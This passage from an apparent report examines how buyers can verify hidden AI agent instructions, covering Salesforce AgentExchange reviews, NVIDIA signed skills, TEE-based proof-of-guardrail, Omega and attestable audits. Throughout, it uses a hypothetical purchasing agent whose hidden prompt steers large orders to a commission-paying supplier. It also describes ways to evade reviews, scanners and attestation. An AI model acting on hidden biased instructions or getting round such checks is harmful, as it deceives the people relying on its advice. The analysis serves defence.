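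Customers can meanwhile try several workarounds. Vaughan suggests using Luna, which in July still sent plaintext in Codex, though it is a weaker model. Another suggestion is to edit Codex's list of models so that Sol and Terra use the older protocol. A Hacker News commenter doubted that changes on the customer's side would work, because OpenAI's servers expect the ciphertext. A customer can also tell the main agent to write a summary of each task to a file before delegating it. The summary has the same weakness as Remizov's copy, and the agent may fail to write it.

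The ciphertext in the session history could still be worth keeping. OpenAI's servers could decrypt it when the subagent started, so OpenAI could in principle decrypt it again after an incident if it still had the key. The customer would have to trust OpenAI that the decrypted text was the original message. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe a way to request decryption.

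## When the platform reviews for the buyer: Salesforce AgentExchange and NVIDIA-verified skills

A buyer who can't read an agent's instructions may be able to rely on someone who can. For about twenty years, software marketplaces have checked the products sellers submit and told buyers whether they passed. Platform review is the oldest answer to closed configurations and probably the cheapest, because one review serves every buyer. The seller also has to reveal the instructions to only one outsider.

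Salesforce, which makes software for managing sales and customer service, now calls its marketplace AgentExchange. In April 2026 it merged the marketplace with the one for Slack, its workplace chat program. *Salesforce Unifies AppExchange, Slack Marketplace, and Agentforce Ecosystem Into Single AgentExchange Marketplace* (Wall, 2026) reports that the combined catalogue has over 13,000 products, including more than 1,000 agents or components for Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents. Wall, who discloses an advisory relationship with Salesforce, also says that every listed product goes through the company's security review.

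### The rules for prompts

Sellers on AgentExchange ship a package containing an agent template and its dependencies rather than a finished agent. According to Salesforce's *Develop and Package Agent Templates Using Scratch Orgs*, those dependencies can include prompt templates, automated workflows and code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. The customer installs the package and sets up the agent from the template.

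Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* has four requirements for the prompts in a package:

- They must not contain sensitive or secret data. The seller can have the agent insert the customer's data at run time, but can't write such data into the text.
- They must not ask users for passwords, API keys or other authentication tokens. They may ask for a one-time password to verify who someone is.
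- The seller must store them by an approved method.
- They must guard against prompt injection. Salesforce leaves the technique to the seller and warns that one may not be enough.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* sets further rules for the actions an agent can take. It bans connections to outside model services such as OpenAI's and Google's, and it requires the agent to ask for confirmation before changing the customer's data or sending an email on someone's behalf.

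These rules protect buyers from careless sellers more than from dishonest ones. The purchasing assistant could comply with all of them and still contain the line about large orders, because that line contains no secrets and no request for a password. The confirmation rule would help only if the manager who sees "Place this $60,000 order?" has some reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Visible templates and hidden code

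For a buyer who wants to read an agent's prompts, the most important rule is the one on where the seller stores them. Salesforce recommends prompt templates wherever possible. A customer can see and copy an installed template but can't edit the original, so a buyer of the purchasing assistant could read every line. But if templates "aren't sufficient", the seller may write the prompts directly into Apex code.

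Salesforce's *Protecting Your Intellectual Property* explains that customers can see many parts of a package they install "so that they can check for malicious content", but not its Apex code, which Salesforce obfuscates. They can see only how to call certain methods, not what the methods do. Salesforce's *Develop and Distribute Apex for Managed Packages* confirms the restriction. Salesforce withholds the source code, whereas Pape and colleagues scrambled the prompt itself. Salesforce still has the Apex, and the model still receives an ordinary prompt.

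A customer may be able to recover the prompt after running the agent. Because of the ban on outside model services, packaged code normally has to reach a model through Salesforce. Salesforce routes all calls to its Models API through the Einstein Trust Layer, which masks personal data and checks the model's responses. The audit record for a request has a field for the prompt's text, according to Salesforce's *Gen Ai Gateway Request DMO*. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) includes a database query for "all input prompts across all applications". To get these records, the customer needs Salesforce's Data Cloud product and has to turn on their collection.

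Salesforce does not say whether the records include prompts from a seller's obfuscated code, but the design suggests they do. A customer could check by running a packaged agent and searching the log. If the prompts are there, Salesforce customers can see the text the model received, which Codex customers can't.

Even a complete log might not reveal a hidden trigger. Apex is program code, so the seller could have it add the extra line only when an order exceeds $50,000. The log from a trial on small orders would then show forty lines of good advice. To find the extra line, the buyer would have to try a large order or check the log after placing one. The code could also drop a competing quote before it writes the prompt, and then no prompt in the log would look wrong.

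The Trust Layer's automatic checks are unlikely to help. Bhonsle lists eight categories in which the layer scores each response, including toxicity, violence and "biased". The last presumably means prejudice against groups of people, so a polite recommendation of an overpriced supplier would pass.

### What the security review inspects

The seller gives Salesforce far more than the customer gets. Salesforce's *Required Materials for Security Review Submission* lists a test account with the package installed, all the Apex code, login details for outside services and, for most products, the results of automated code scans. Reviewers generally follow the customer's data, so if the product sends data to the seller's own server, they test that server too.

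According to Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works*, the company typically takes one to two weeks to check that a submission is complete and another three to four to test it. The seller pays a fee unless the product is free. Salesforce calls the review "a black-box, time-limited process" and admits that it sometimes misses types of problem at first. "Black-box" is an odd term here, because it usually means testing a program without looking inside, and Salesforce requires the code. A reviewer could presumably read every prompt in that code, but it is unclear whether anyone does.

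The review is mainly a search for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. Salesforce's *Prepare for the AgentExchange Security Review* describes the aim as helping the seller find vulnerabilities that "a hacker, malware, or other threat" could exploit. This is useful to buyers, because an insecure agent can expose their data even if its seller is honest. But the seller of the purchasing assistant could make it give corrupt recommendations without breaking into anything, even if its code were perfectly secure.

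Salesforce makes "no guarantees regarding the quality or security" of partners' products, whether or not it has reviewed them, and makes customers responsible for evaluating them (*Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions*, 2023). When a product's prompts are in Apex, customers have to evaluate it without reading them.

### When Salesforce reviews a new version

Most new versions go on sale without another full review. In an example from Salesforce's *Listing Readiness for Managed Packages*, version 1.0.0 of a product passes review, and the seller builds versions 1.1.0, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 from it. Salesforce treats all three as ready to list without reviewing them.

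Salesforce re-reviews some products after listing them. According to *Periodic Security Re-Reviews on AgentExchange*, it selects them based on risk and time since listing, and a significant change makes a re-review likely. It may not re-review a product with a low risk score at all. In an older version of the policy, *Periodic Re-Reviews*, Salesforce promised to re-review every listed product between six months and two years after listing, but the current version gives no interval. A seller that fails typically has 60 days to fix the problems, and in extreme cases Salesforce removes the listing from public view. Sellers can't recall components that customers have already installed, so removing a listing presumably protects only new buyers.

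Salesforce has good reason to be lenient, since many upgrades fix bugs and making customers wait a month for a security patch could do more harm than good. But a dishonest seller could submit the purchasing assistant with only its forty honest lines, pass the review, and add the dishonest one in the next release. Salesforce doesn't disclose exactly what its risk reports measure, but one extra line seems unlikely to count as a significant change.

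A listing shows the current version, the last version that Salesforce reviewed, and the date of that review. When the two versions differ, which Salesforce describes as common, the buyer can see that the approval applies to an earlier release, but not what the seller has changed since.

### NVIDIA's open alternative

The chipmaker NVIDIA introduced its verified skills in May 2026. They teach agents to use NVIDIA's own software. NVIDIA's product teams write the skills, so the company is checking its own work, whereas Salesforce reviews other companies' products. However, anyone can download and read the skills, so buyers can compare NVIDIA's results with the text instead of taking them on trust.

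NVIDIA scans each skill with SkillSpector before publication. The scanner looks for ordinary software problems, such as vulnerable dependencies and scripts that could send data out, and for problems specific to agents, such as hidden instructions and prompt injection. It also checks whether the skill's stated purpose matches the access it requests and what its files do. This last check is the most relevant to the purchasing assistant. A scanner that could interpret the text might well flag an instruction to favour a named supplier in a tool whose stated purpose is neutral comparison. There would be much less evidence of a mismatch if the instruction only recommended "proven regional capacity".

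NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends the SkillSpector scanner to anyone deciding whether to install a skill. Sellers can run the scanner too, so a dishonest seller could keep rewording a skill until it passed.

NVIDIA has since added tests of whether its skills work, and describes three tiers of evaluation in a later post. The first checks safety and structure, and the second looks for duplicated guidance. In the third, agents do tasks with and without the skill in two separate test setups, and NVIDIA reports the difference in scores as "Skill Lift". This would expose a useless skill, but a purchasing assistant that gave good advice on small orders and bad advice on large ones could still score well unless the test tasks included large orders.

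### What the signature proves

NVIDIA also signs each verified skill. It computes a hash of every file in the skill's folder, signs the list of hashes with a private key that only NVIDIA has, and puts the signature in a separate file called `skill.oms.sig`. After downloading the skill, the user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against a certificate from NVIDIA. The check fails if even one character in a signed file has changed.

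A hash alone would show that two copies match. The signature also shows that the files came from whoever holds NVIDIA's key, which helps a user who gets the skill from another site, such as skills.sh or ClawHub. Signing also makes it hard for a publisher to deny that it released a particular text.

But a valid signature does not mean that the instructions are good. If the seller of the purchasing assistant signed all forty-one lines, the signature would be valid and would prove that the bias was the seller's own work. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the text is current, since an old release with a known fault normally still passes. Someone who stole the signing key could also produce a valid signature for any text.

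NVIDIA's suggested command for checking a signature has a smaller gap. It includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which makes the checking program skip any file the signature doesn't cover, so someone redistributing a skill could add a file without causing the check to fail. The added file can matter even if the signed instructions never mention it. For instance, when a Python script loads a standard module, Python may instead load a planted file of the same name from the script's own folder. Leaving out the option makes the check stricter. NVIDIA described its signing of skills in May as a public experiment, so the procedure may well change.

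A seller could sign an encrypted skill in the same way, because signing doesn't require the text to be readable. Buyers would know who sent the file but couldn't read its instructions.

### What the skill card adds

Each verified skill comes with a skill card, a structured file that names the skill's owner and describes what it does, its licence, its dependencies, and its known limits and risks. NVIDIA's example is a developer building a delivery-scheduling agent and considering the skill for cuOpt, NVIDIA's route-planning software. The developer can learn from the card who wrote the skill, what it accesses beyond the cuOpt service, and whether anyone has tested the planner on real routing problems.

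NVIDIA argues that nobody has to audit each installation by hand, because the agent loads the card with the skill. That is reasonable for routine questions about licences and dependencies, but too optimistic as a general rule, because a card contains the publisher's own statements. NVIDIA has released its card template and a card generator for others to use, and says that software can fill in all the required fields for a person to verify. A dishonest seller could use the template and leave the commission out. If the skill is open, a buyer can at least compare the card with the skill's instructions.

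### From the review to the run

The general weakness of platform review is that the text that later runs may not be the text the reviewer approved, for example because an upgrade wasn't reviewed. NVIDIA's process is stricter here because it scans skills before publication and requires a new signature when a file changes.

Neither process controls what an agent fetches while it is working. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless skill past scanners in June 2026, even though the skill relied on outside content that could change later. A signature on such a skill would remain valid after the change because the signed files would be the same. A hash check each time the agent runs would also pass, for the same reason.

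AgentExchange products can use outside services too. Salesforce tests those services during the review, but the next day the seller could change what its server sends without releasing a new version of the package. Wall calls the marketplace's controls "necessary but not sufficient" and asks who decides when an agent's behaviour drifts after a customer has deployed it. A reviewer could reduce the problem by refusing any agent that takes instructions from a server the seller controls, but that would also rule out some honest designs, such as a purchasing assistant that downloads new import rules every week.

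### The reviewer's own position

Salesforce earns money from the products it reviews. According to Salesforce's *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?*, it takes 15% of each sale. If 500 firms each paid $1,000 a year for the purchasing assistant, Salesforce would receive $75,000 a year, which it would lose if it removed the listing.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that such arrangements can distort judgement. In 2013 the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

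Salesforce is better placed than the Gujarat auditors in one respect, because a seller on AgentExchange can't switch to a more lenient reviewer. Salesforce also has a reputation to protect, and a scandal could cost it far more than its share of one product's sales. Its fee for retesting code that failed the first time also gives it a small incentive to be strict. These pressures probably work well against data theft, which victims tend to notice. They are weaker against biased advice that customers may never recognise, since undiscovered faults do little harm to the marketplace's reputation.

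Even a reviewer with no financial stake would find prompts hard to review. Reviewers of ordinary code can search for known kinds of mistakes, but reviewers of a prompt have to predict how a model will act on it in a business they have never seen. Salesforce could read the line about "proven regional capacity" but wouldn't know how many of the customer's suppliers have it, and the customer, who does know, can't read the line if the seller has put it in Apex.

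Salesforce could narrow this gap by requiring sellers to keep any text that affects a recommendation in visible templates. Sellers would object that competitors could then buy one licence and copy the text. A milder rule would make sellers declare any payments from companies their agents might recommend. The current rules for prompts don't require this. A reviewer who knew about the commission would have a reason to check "regional capacity" more closely.

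## Proving that a safety filter ran: Proof-of-Guardrail

A buyer who downloads one of NVIDIA's skills can check the signature against the files. Many agents run on the seller's own servers, so the buyer can only exchange messages with them and has no files to check. The seller could advertise a guardrail and leave it switched off.

Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with a fictional investment adviser. Its seller promises "fact-checked responses", but the fact-checker isn't running. A hidden system prompt tells the model to encourage people to buy the seller's own stock, "even if you need to exaggerate projections".

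*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a seller to prove that a particular guardrail ran on a particular answer without revealing the agent's instructions. The seller runs an open-source guardrail and the private agent together inside a TEE, and the TEE platform signs a statement about the guardrail's code.

### What the platform signs

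Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which program produced a result. Jin and colleagues write the computation as

$$r = f(x, s)$$

where $x$ is the user's input, $r$ is the response, $f$ is a public program and $s$ is a secret input. In their system $f$ is a wrapper that contains the guardrail and stands between the agent and everything it reads, writes or calls. The secret $s$ is the seller's agent, including its system prompt.

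When the TEE loads $f$, it computes a hash $m$ of the program, called the measurement. The seller supplies $s$ only afterwards, so $m$ is the same whatever the secret contains. Once $f$ has produced a response, it computes a second hash,

$$d = \mathsf{Hash}(x, r)$$

and asks the platform for an attestation document. The document contains $m$ and $d$ and carries the platform's signature, made with a key that the seller can't reach.

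The user checks that the signature is valid under the platform's published certificate, that $m$ matches the measurement of the open-source program, and that $d$ matches the hash of the input and response the user has.

The third check is useful only because $f$ is public. The platform signs whatever value of $d$ the program gives it, so a different program could supply the hash of a text that no guardrail had checked. But that program would have a different $m$. If $m$ is correct, the program is $f$, and anyone can confirm from its code that it applies the guardrail before computing $d$.

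### One exchange in order

Suppose the seller of the purchasing assistant hosts it this way on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Jin and colleagues used for their experiments. AWS calls its TEEs Nitro Enclaves. The exchange would go as follows:

1. The seller packs the wrapper, the guardrail and a minimal version of Linux into one file, the enclave image, and publishes the source code.
2. AWS starts the image. Its hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server among virtual machines, records several measurements. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, one covers the whole image and another only the application code.
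3. The seller loads the assistant's forty-one lines of instructions into the running enclave.
4. The buyer asks which of three quotes to accept for a $60,000 order. The question passes through the seller's ordinary server, because an enclave has no network connection of its own.
5. The assistant works out a recommendation. Its only route to a language model is a relay inside the enclave, where the guardrail checks the input, the tool calls and the output.
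6. The wrapper hashes the question and the recommendation. The hypervisor signs a document containing that hash, the measurements and the time.
7. The buyer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and hashes the question and answer.

If everything matches, the buyer knows that the guardrail ran on this question and answer, but the assistant may still have recommended the supplier that pays the seller a commission.

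The buyer also needs a reliable source for the expected measurement. The safest way is to rebuild the image from the source code, but few buyers could do that. Those who copy the value from the seller's website have to trust the seller that it matches the published code, unless someone else has rebuilt the image and confirmed it. An attestation document whose measurements are all zeros can't verify the code, because AWS issues these for enclaves in debug mode.

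Jin and colleagues' demonstration, a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, gives a weaker guarantee than the full design because its signed hash covers only the response. A valid document doesn't show which question the agent was answering, so "Yes, that supplier is reliable" could have been about a different supplier. A seller might also present an old answer as a new one. The time in the document helps guard against this, and AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes an optional field for a nonce, a one-time value that the user supplies to show that the document is new. Sahara AI's sample document doesn't include a nonce.

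The demonstration agent also appears to write its answer twice, once for the enclave to hash and once for the chat. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. In the chat, the agent advises against putting in "the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The advice is the same, but the proof covers only the attested text, so a user should read that version. The chat message also includes the line "tee_verified: true", which proves nothing because the agent could write it without any attestation.

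Even the full design doesn't prevent a dishonest seller from choosing among several answers. Since the seller's server carries all the messages, the seller could put the same question to the assistant ten times and forward the answer they liked best, and all ten answers would have valid proofs.

### Speed, cost and simulated attacks

Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails on agents built on OpenClaw and running GPT-5.1. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out the factual claims in a response and searches the web to verify them. The researchers compared average times inside and outside an enclave.

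| Step | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response (safety test) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the response (fact-checking test) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Generating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. Times varied so much between responses that the percentages are rough. Still, the delay seems tolerable for a chatbot. With Loki, most of the wait comes from the fact-checking, which even on an ordinary server takes about eight times as long as writing the response.

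The slowdown comes from encryption and from relaying network traffic in and out of the enclave. Consistent with this, *An Analysis of AWS Nitro Enclaves for Database Workloads* (Lutsch, Franck and colleagues, 2025) found that a database ran at full speed inside an enclave but lost up to 92.5% of its throughput when its users were outside. An agent slows down much less, presumably because it exchanges few messages and spends most of its time waiting for a model.

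The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $138 for a 30-day month. A small machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month. The enclave server costs 18.5 times as much mainly because it needs enough memory to hold the whole enclave image. A business selling purchasing advice could easily afford that, but a hobbyist giving an agent away might not.

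To test the proofs, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This shows that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly. But a dishonest seller has little reason to tamper with the proof if it can get a bad answer past the guardrail instead, and the experiment didn't test how hard that would be.

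### When the guardrail misses

Llama Guard's recall on unsafe items was 0.54, so it missed 46% of them. The TEE would still have signed a valid proof for each item Llama Guard missed, because the guardrail did run. Llama Guard's precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of its alarms were false. Loki missed 19% of the non-factual items and wrongly rejected 39% of the factual ones.

These rates come from standard test sets, not from attempts to fool these particular filters. A dishonest seller could do more damage because the guardrail has to be open source, which lets the seller run a private copy and, as with NVIDIA's scanner, keep rewording the text until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with a valid proof attached. They warn that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

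The purchasing assistant wouldn't need any such effort. Llama Guard would pass its polite recommendation, as Salesforce's Trust Layer probably would. Loki searches the web, where it would find nothing about the firm's private quotes. Even if both guardrails worked perfectly, the line about large orders would still take effect.

A proof would ease the problem Akerlof described only if it were harder for dishonest sellers to obtain than for honest ones. But running Llama Guard costs both the same $138 a month, and if the badge brings dishonest sellers more customers than it brings honest ones, buyers could end up worse off.

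A guardrail written for purchasing would be more useful because it could calculate each supplier's total cost from the quotes and attach the comparison to every recommendation. Hidden instructions can't change the result of a fixed calculation, though they can sometimes sway a language model. The buyer would then see that the recommended supplier cost $4,000 more, and could ask why. Jin and colleagues advise users to demand proofs for "best-practice" guardrails, but they leave it to researchers and the wider community to decide which ones qualify.

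### Keeping programs out of the secret part

The proof also depends on the secret agent being unable to interfere with the wrapper around it. The TEE measures the wrapper but not the agent, so an agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might switch off the guardrail or request a signature on text the guardrail never checked, without changing $m$. In *ClawGuard*, a post announcing the prototype, Jin promises strong assurance only "assuming no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". This is a large assumption for OpenClaw, because its agents normally run commands as part of their work.

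Jin and colleagues propose restricting the secret part to non-executable text, such as prompts. All the code would then be in the measured program, where anyone could inspect it. The wrapper would also have to withhold any tool that runs commands, since a hidden prompt could include instructions for the model to use it.

This restriction may be more useful to buyers than the guardrail. The seller could no longer hide the bias in code, as a seller on AgentExchange could in Apex, and would have to put it in the prompt. But many useful skills contain scripts, which sellers would have to publish or do without.

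### Who the buyer has to trust

The buyer still has to trust several parties, starting with AWS, although Jin and colleagues present their system as a way to avoid relying on an outside auditor. Lutsch and colleagues explain that Nitro Enclaves keep out the company renting the server, which here is the seller, but not AWS. AWS controls the hypervisor and could in theory install a modified one. Other TEEs, such as Intel's and AMD's, aim to protect a program from the cloud company as well, so their users mainly have to trust the chip maker.

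AWS commits in its service terms to its controls against access by its own staff. On servers with its Graviton5 chip, it has also formally verified the part of the hypervisor that separates virtual machines, which means it has proved mathematically that this part does what its specification requires. The server type in Jin and colleagues' experiment uses an Intel chip, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

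The models run outside the enclave. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1, so it could read the seller's secret prompt. Llama Guard ran behind an interface operated by the company OpenRouter, so the proof showed that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict, but not that OpenRouter ran the right model. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service.

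Finally, the buyer has to trust the wrapper's code. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to assume that an attacker controls the server next to the enclave. With a hosted agent, that server belongs to the seller, so the wrapper has to withstand attacks by the seller. Jin and colleagues also assume that the seller may read every question and answer, so the design doesn't protect the buyer's secrets from the seller.

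### Weaknesses in the hardware

Proofs about a program can be made without trusted hardware, but they require far more computation. A proof that uses a TEE is only as reliable as the hardware's signature, and between October 2025 and November 2026 researchers published several ways to undermine those signatures on Intel and AMD servers.

Some attacks require a device between the processor and its memory. The security news site The Hacker News (2025) reported that one of them, TEE.fail, had extracted the keys used for attestation. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from about $159 of parts. The researchers used it to make a virtual machine containing a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one on Intel's current system for protecting virtual machines.

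Other attacks work through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root attestation secret from an older AMD server chip. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Mior in November. Mior gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. It requires control of the server's hypervisor and startup firmware. AMD released one fix and planned to send server makers another in December.

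The chip makers don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its protection doesn't cover them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fixing the underlying weakness would require changing the memory encryption hardware, and that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack.

Who controls the machine therefore matters a great deal. The purchasing assistant's seller is the person most likely to want a false proof about it. A seller who owns the server has physical access to it and controls the hypervisor, while one who rents from a large cloud company has neither and would need an accomplice there. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how the machine is physically protected, and says that an owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls.

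Another flaw concerns the connection to the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a user can verify a genuine TEE and then unknowingly send data to another machine. This is serious for services that promise privacy, but it does less harm to proof-of-guardrail because the signed hash is tied to the response rather than the connection.

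### Omega: measuring the agent as well

A seller using proof-of-guardrail can replace the hidden instructions without changing $m$. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that makes such a change detectable by measuring the agent's prompts. Omega also measures the agent's code, the language model and any add-on weights, the policy that limits what the agent may do, and the software underneath them. It runs the model inside the protected area, on an NVIDIA graphics processor that has its own attestation, so the prompts don't have to go to an outside model company. However, the seller has to use a model that it can run itself.

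Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega therefore takes one measurement of each part that rarely changes and reuses it. For each request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, which adds about 0.2 seconds. The user receives a report that combines the old and new measurements with a nonce. A proof made with a program called Tamarin shows that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

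Omega also lets the buyer set rules for the agent's tool calls, such as allowing only one purchase per request, and enforces those rules outside the agent. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, and with one large open model these succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the type of attack. With suitable rules none succeeded, although for one type the rule was to ask the user for permission, so blocking the attack depended on the user refusing. The researchers wrote the rules knowing which attacks they would face. Even with the rules, the agent under attack made the correct tool call for only 81% of tasks, compared with 99% without an attack.

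A firm using the purchasing assistant could have Omega block any order above $50,000 until a manager approved it. Like Salesforce's confirmation rule, this would help only if the manager had a reason to doubt the recommendation.

The researchers tested their Omega prototype without two parts of its design: trusted boot, which checks each layer of software as it starts, and the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the software controlling them. They also exclude physical attacks. Their server used AMD chips from a generation that the Mior team considers potentially vulnerable but did not test. The Tamarin proof assumes that hardware reports cannot be forged.

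Like a signature, attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, puts it. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against models with backdoors. Model attestation would stop someone from swapping in a different model, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the one the provider registered.

For a closed configuration, the agent's measurement works like SIGIL's published hash, with the advantage of coming from the machine running the agent. If an auditor had read the purchasing assistant's instructions, or tested them inside a TEE, and published the measurement, the buyer could confirm that the audited version produced today's recommendation.

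## Auditing the text in private: Attestable Audits and approved-prompt checks

A seller who won't show the purchasing assistant's instructions to a person may be willing to show them to a program. The program would run inside a TEE, read or test the instructions, and release only a verdict and a hash of the text it examined. The buyer would also need to know that the assistant runs the same text afterwards. One prototype handles both the private audit and the later check for whole language models, but the components for doing this with prompts and skills exist separately.

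### An audit with secrets on both sides

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stand-off. A model provider won't hand over its weights, and an auditor won't hand over its test questions, because the provider could then prepare the model for them. A user wants to know that the model answering today is the one that passed. The audit and its later use go as follows:

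1. The TEE starts from a published program and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Attestation shows that the public key came from that program.
2. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the model for that key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the tests in a sandbox and produces one overall result.
4. The TEE hashes the model and the audit materials. The platform signs a statement linking those hashes to the result, which goes into a public log.
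5. When a user later asks a question, a TEE loads the model and compares its hash with the logged one. If they differ, it shuts down. Otherwise the user gets an answer with a signed statement linking the model, question, answer and audit result.

The pseudocode for step 4 has the platform sign only the two hashes and publishes the result separately, so someone could attach a better score to a genuine signature. A working version would have to sign the result too, as the paper's main text describes.

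### Scores and costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave, compressing the model to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave | Ordinary server, same number of cores | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
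|---|---|---|---|
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself barely changed the scores. The graphics processor scored higher mainly because it ran a more precise version of the model that accepted longer inputs.

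By the figures in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary server. The researchers expect the overhead to be around five times on a graphics processor with its own TEE support, the kind of hardware Omega uses.

Even the higher figure is tolerable for an audit, which has to run only once per version. If an auditor gave the purchasing assistant 500 test orders and each answer took 300 tokens, the answers would cost about $9 and take 23 hours in this enclave, whereas Salesforce's reviewers need about a month.

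### From a model to a prompt

Schnabl and colleagues audited a model using their own system prompts, such as an instruction to act as a professional summariser. The purchasing assistant's buyer would learn very little from a good score, because none of the seller's forty-one lines was in the context.

For an audit of those lines, the seller would upload them as another secret, and the TEE would test the model and the instructions together. The signed statement would need a hash of each, since instructions that work well with one model may not with another. If the assistant uses a commercial model outside the TEE, the model's host can again read the instructions, and the TEE can record the model's name but can't hash the model itself.

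A later design with a nearly identical name comes closer to what a prompt needs. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, lets the secret $S$ be source code, model weights or an application's configuration. For a text that needs no compiling, the signed data comes down to

$$d = (H(S),\, C,\, V)$$

where $H(S)$ is the hash of the secret, $C$ is the public description of the audit and $V$ is the verdict. The design assumes that the seller may cheat. A seller who presented a good verdict alongside a different text would fail, because the hashes wouldn't match. Imamura's prototype checks Python scripts with Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes. It issues signed verdicts but doesn't include the later comparison with a running system.

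Bandit scans code, so it would find nothing in forty-one lines of English instructions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) instead uses a language model, which searches the private files and may answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A second model, acting for the outside party, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and draws a conclusion from the replies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method in which a model inside a TEE scores an agent's private code for backdoors and ties the score to the code's hash.

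Rowstron tried the method on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking five broad questions about each. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Rowstron ran the audits once with the right paper and once with a deliberately wrong one. With the wrong paper, the system answered every time that the code did not implement it. Three of the five questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, did not concern the paper, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers. But 18 of those 63 answers changed between the two runs, so a verdict on a matter of judgement may depend partly on chance. Rowstron emulated the TEE and used Google's Gemini over the internet, so the experiment tested how well the auditor read the material but not whether it could keep it secret.

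### The purchasing assistant under audit

Suppose an industry body writes an audit program for purchasing assistants. Inside the TEE, a language model reads an assistant's instructions and lists every company name and condition it finds. The program then uses them to build test orders. It submits the same three quotes for a $40,000 order and a $60,000 order, then swaps the suppliers' names and runs the tests again. The assistant fails if its recommendation follows the supplier's name instead of the price.

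The original line about large orders would probably fail both the reading and the test. A major advantage of auditing in private is that this program can take the $50,000 figure from the text, whereas someone testing the assistant from outside would have to guess that its behaviour changes at that amount.

The disguised version about "proven regional capacity" is harder to check. The program could still find that the assistant recommends a more expensive supplier on large orders, but like Salesforce's reviewers, it has no information about the buyer's region. The buyer could judge the preference from a sentence describing it, but that sentence would reveal part of what the seller wants to hide.

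### Refusing any other text

A seller could pass the audit and then put the line back, just as it could after a Salesforce review. To prevent this, the auditor can publish a hash of the approved text, and the system that runs the assistant can reject any text with a different hash.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) include such a check in a system for agents that work across organisations. Before calling the model, a separate program compares the model, the tools and a SHA-256 hash (a 256-bit fingerprint) of the system prompt with the approved ones. If anything differs, the program rejects the request.

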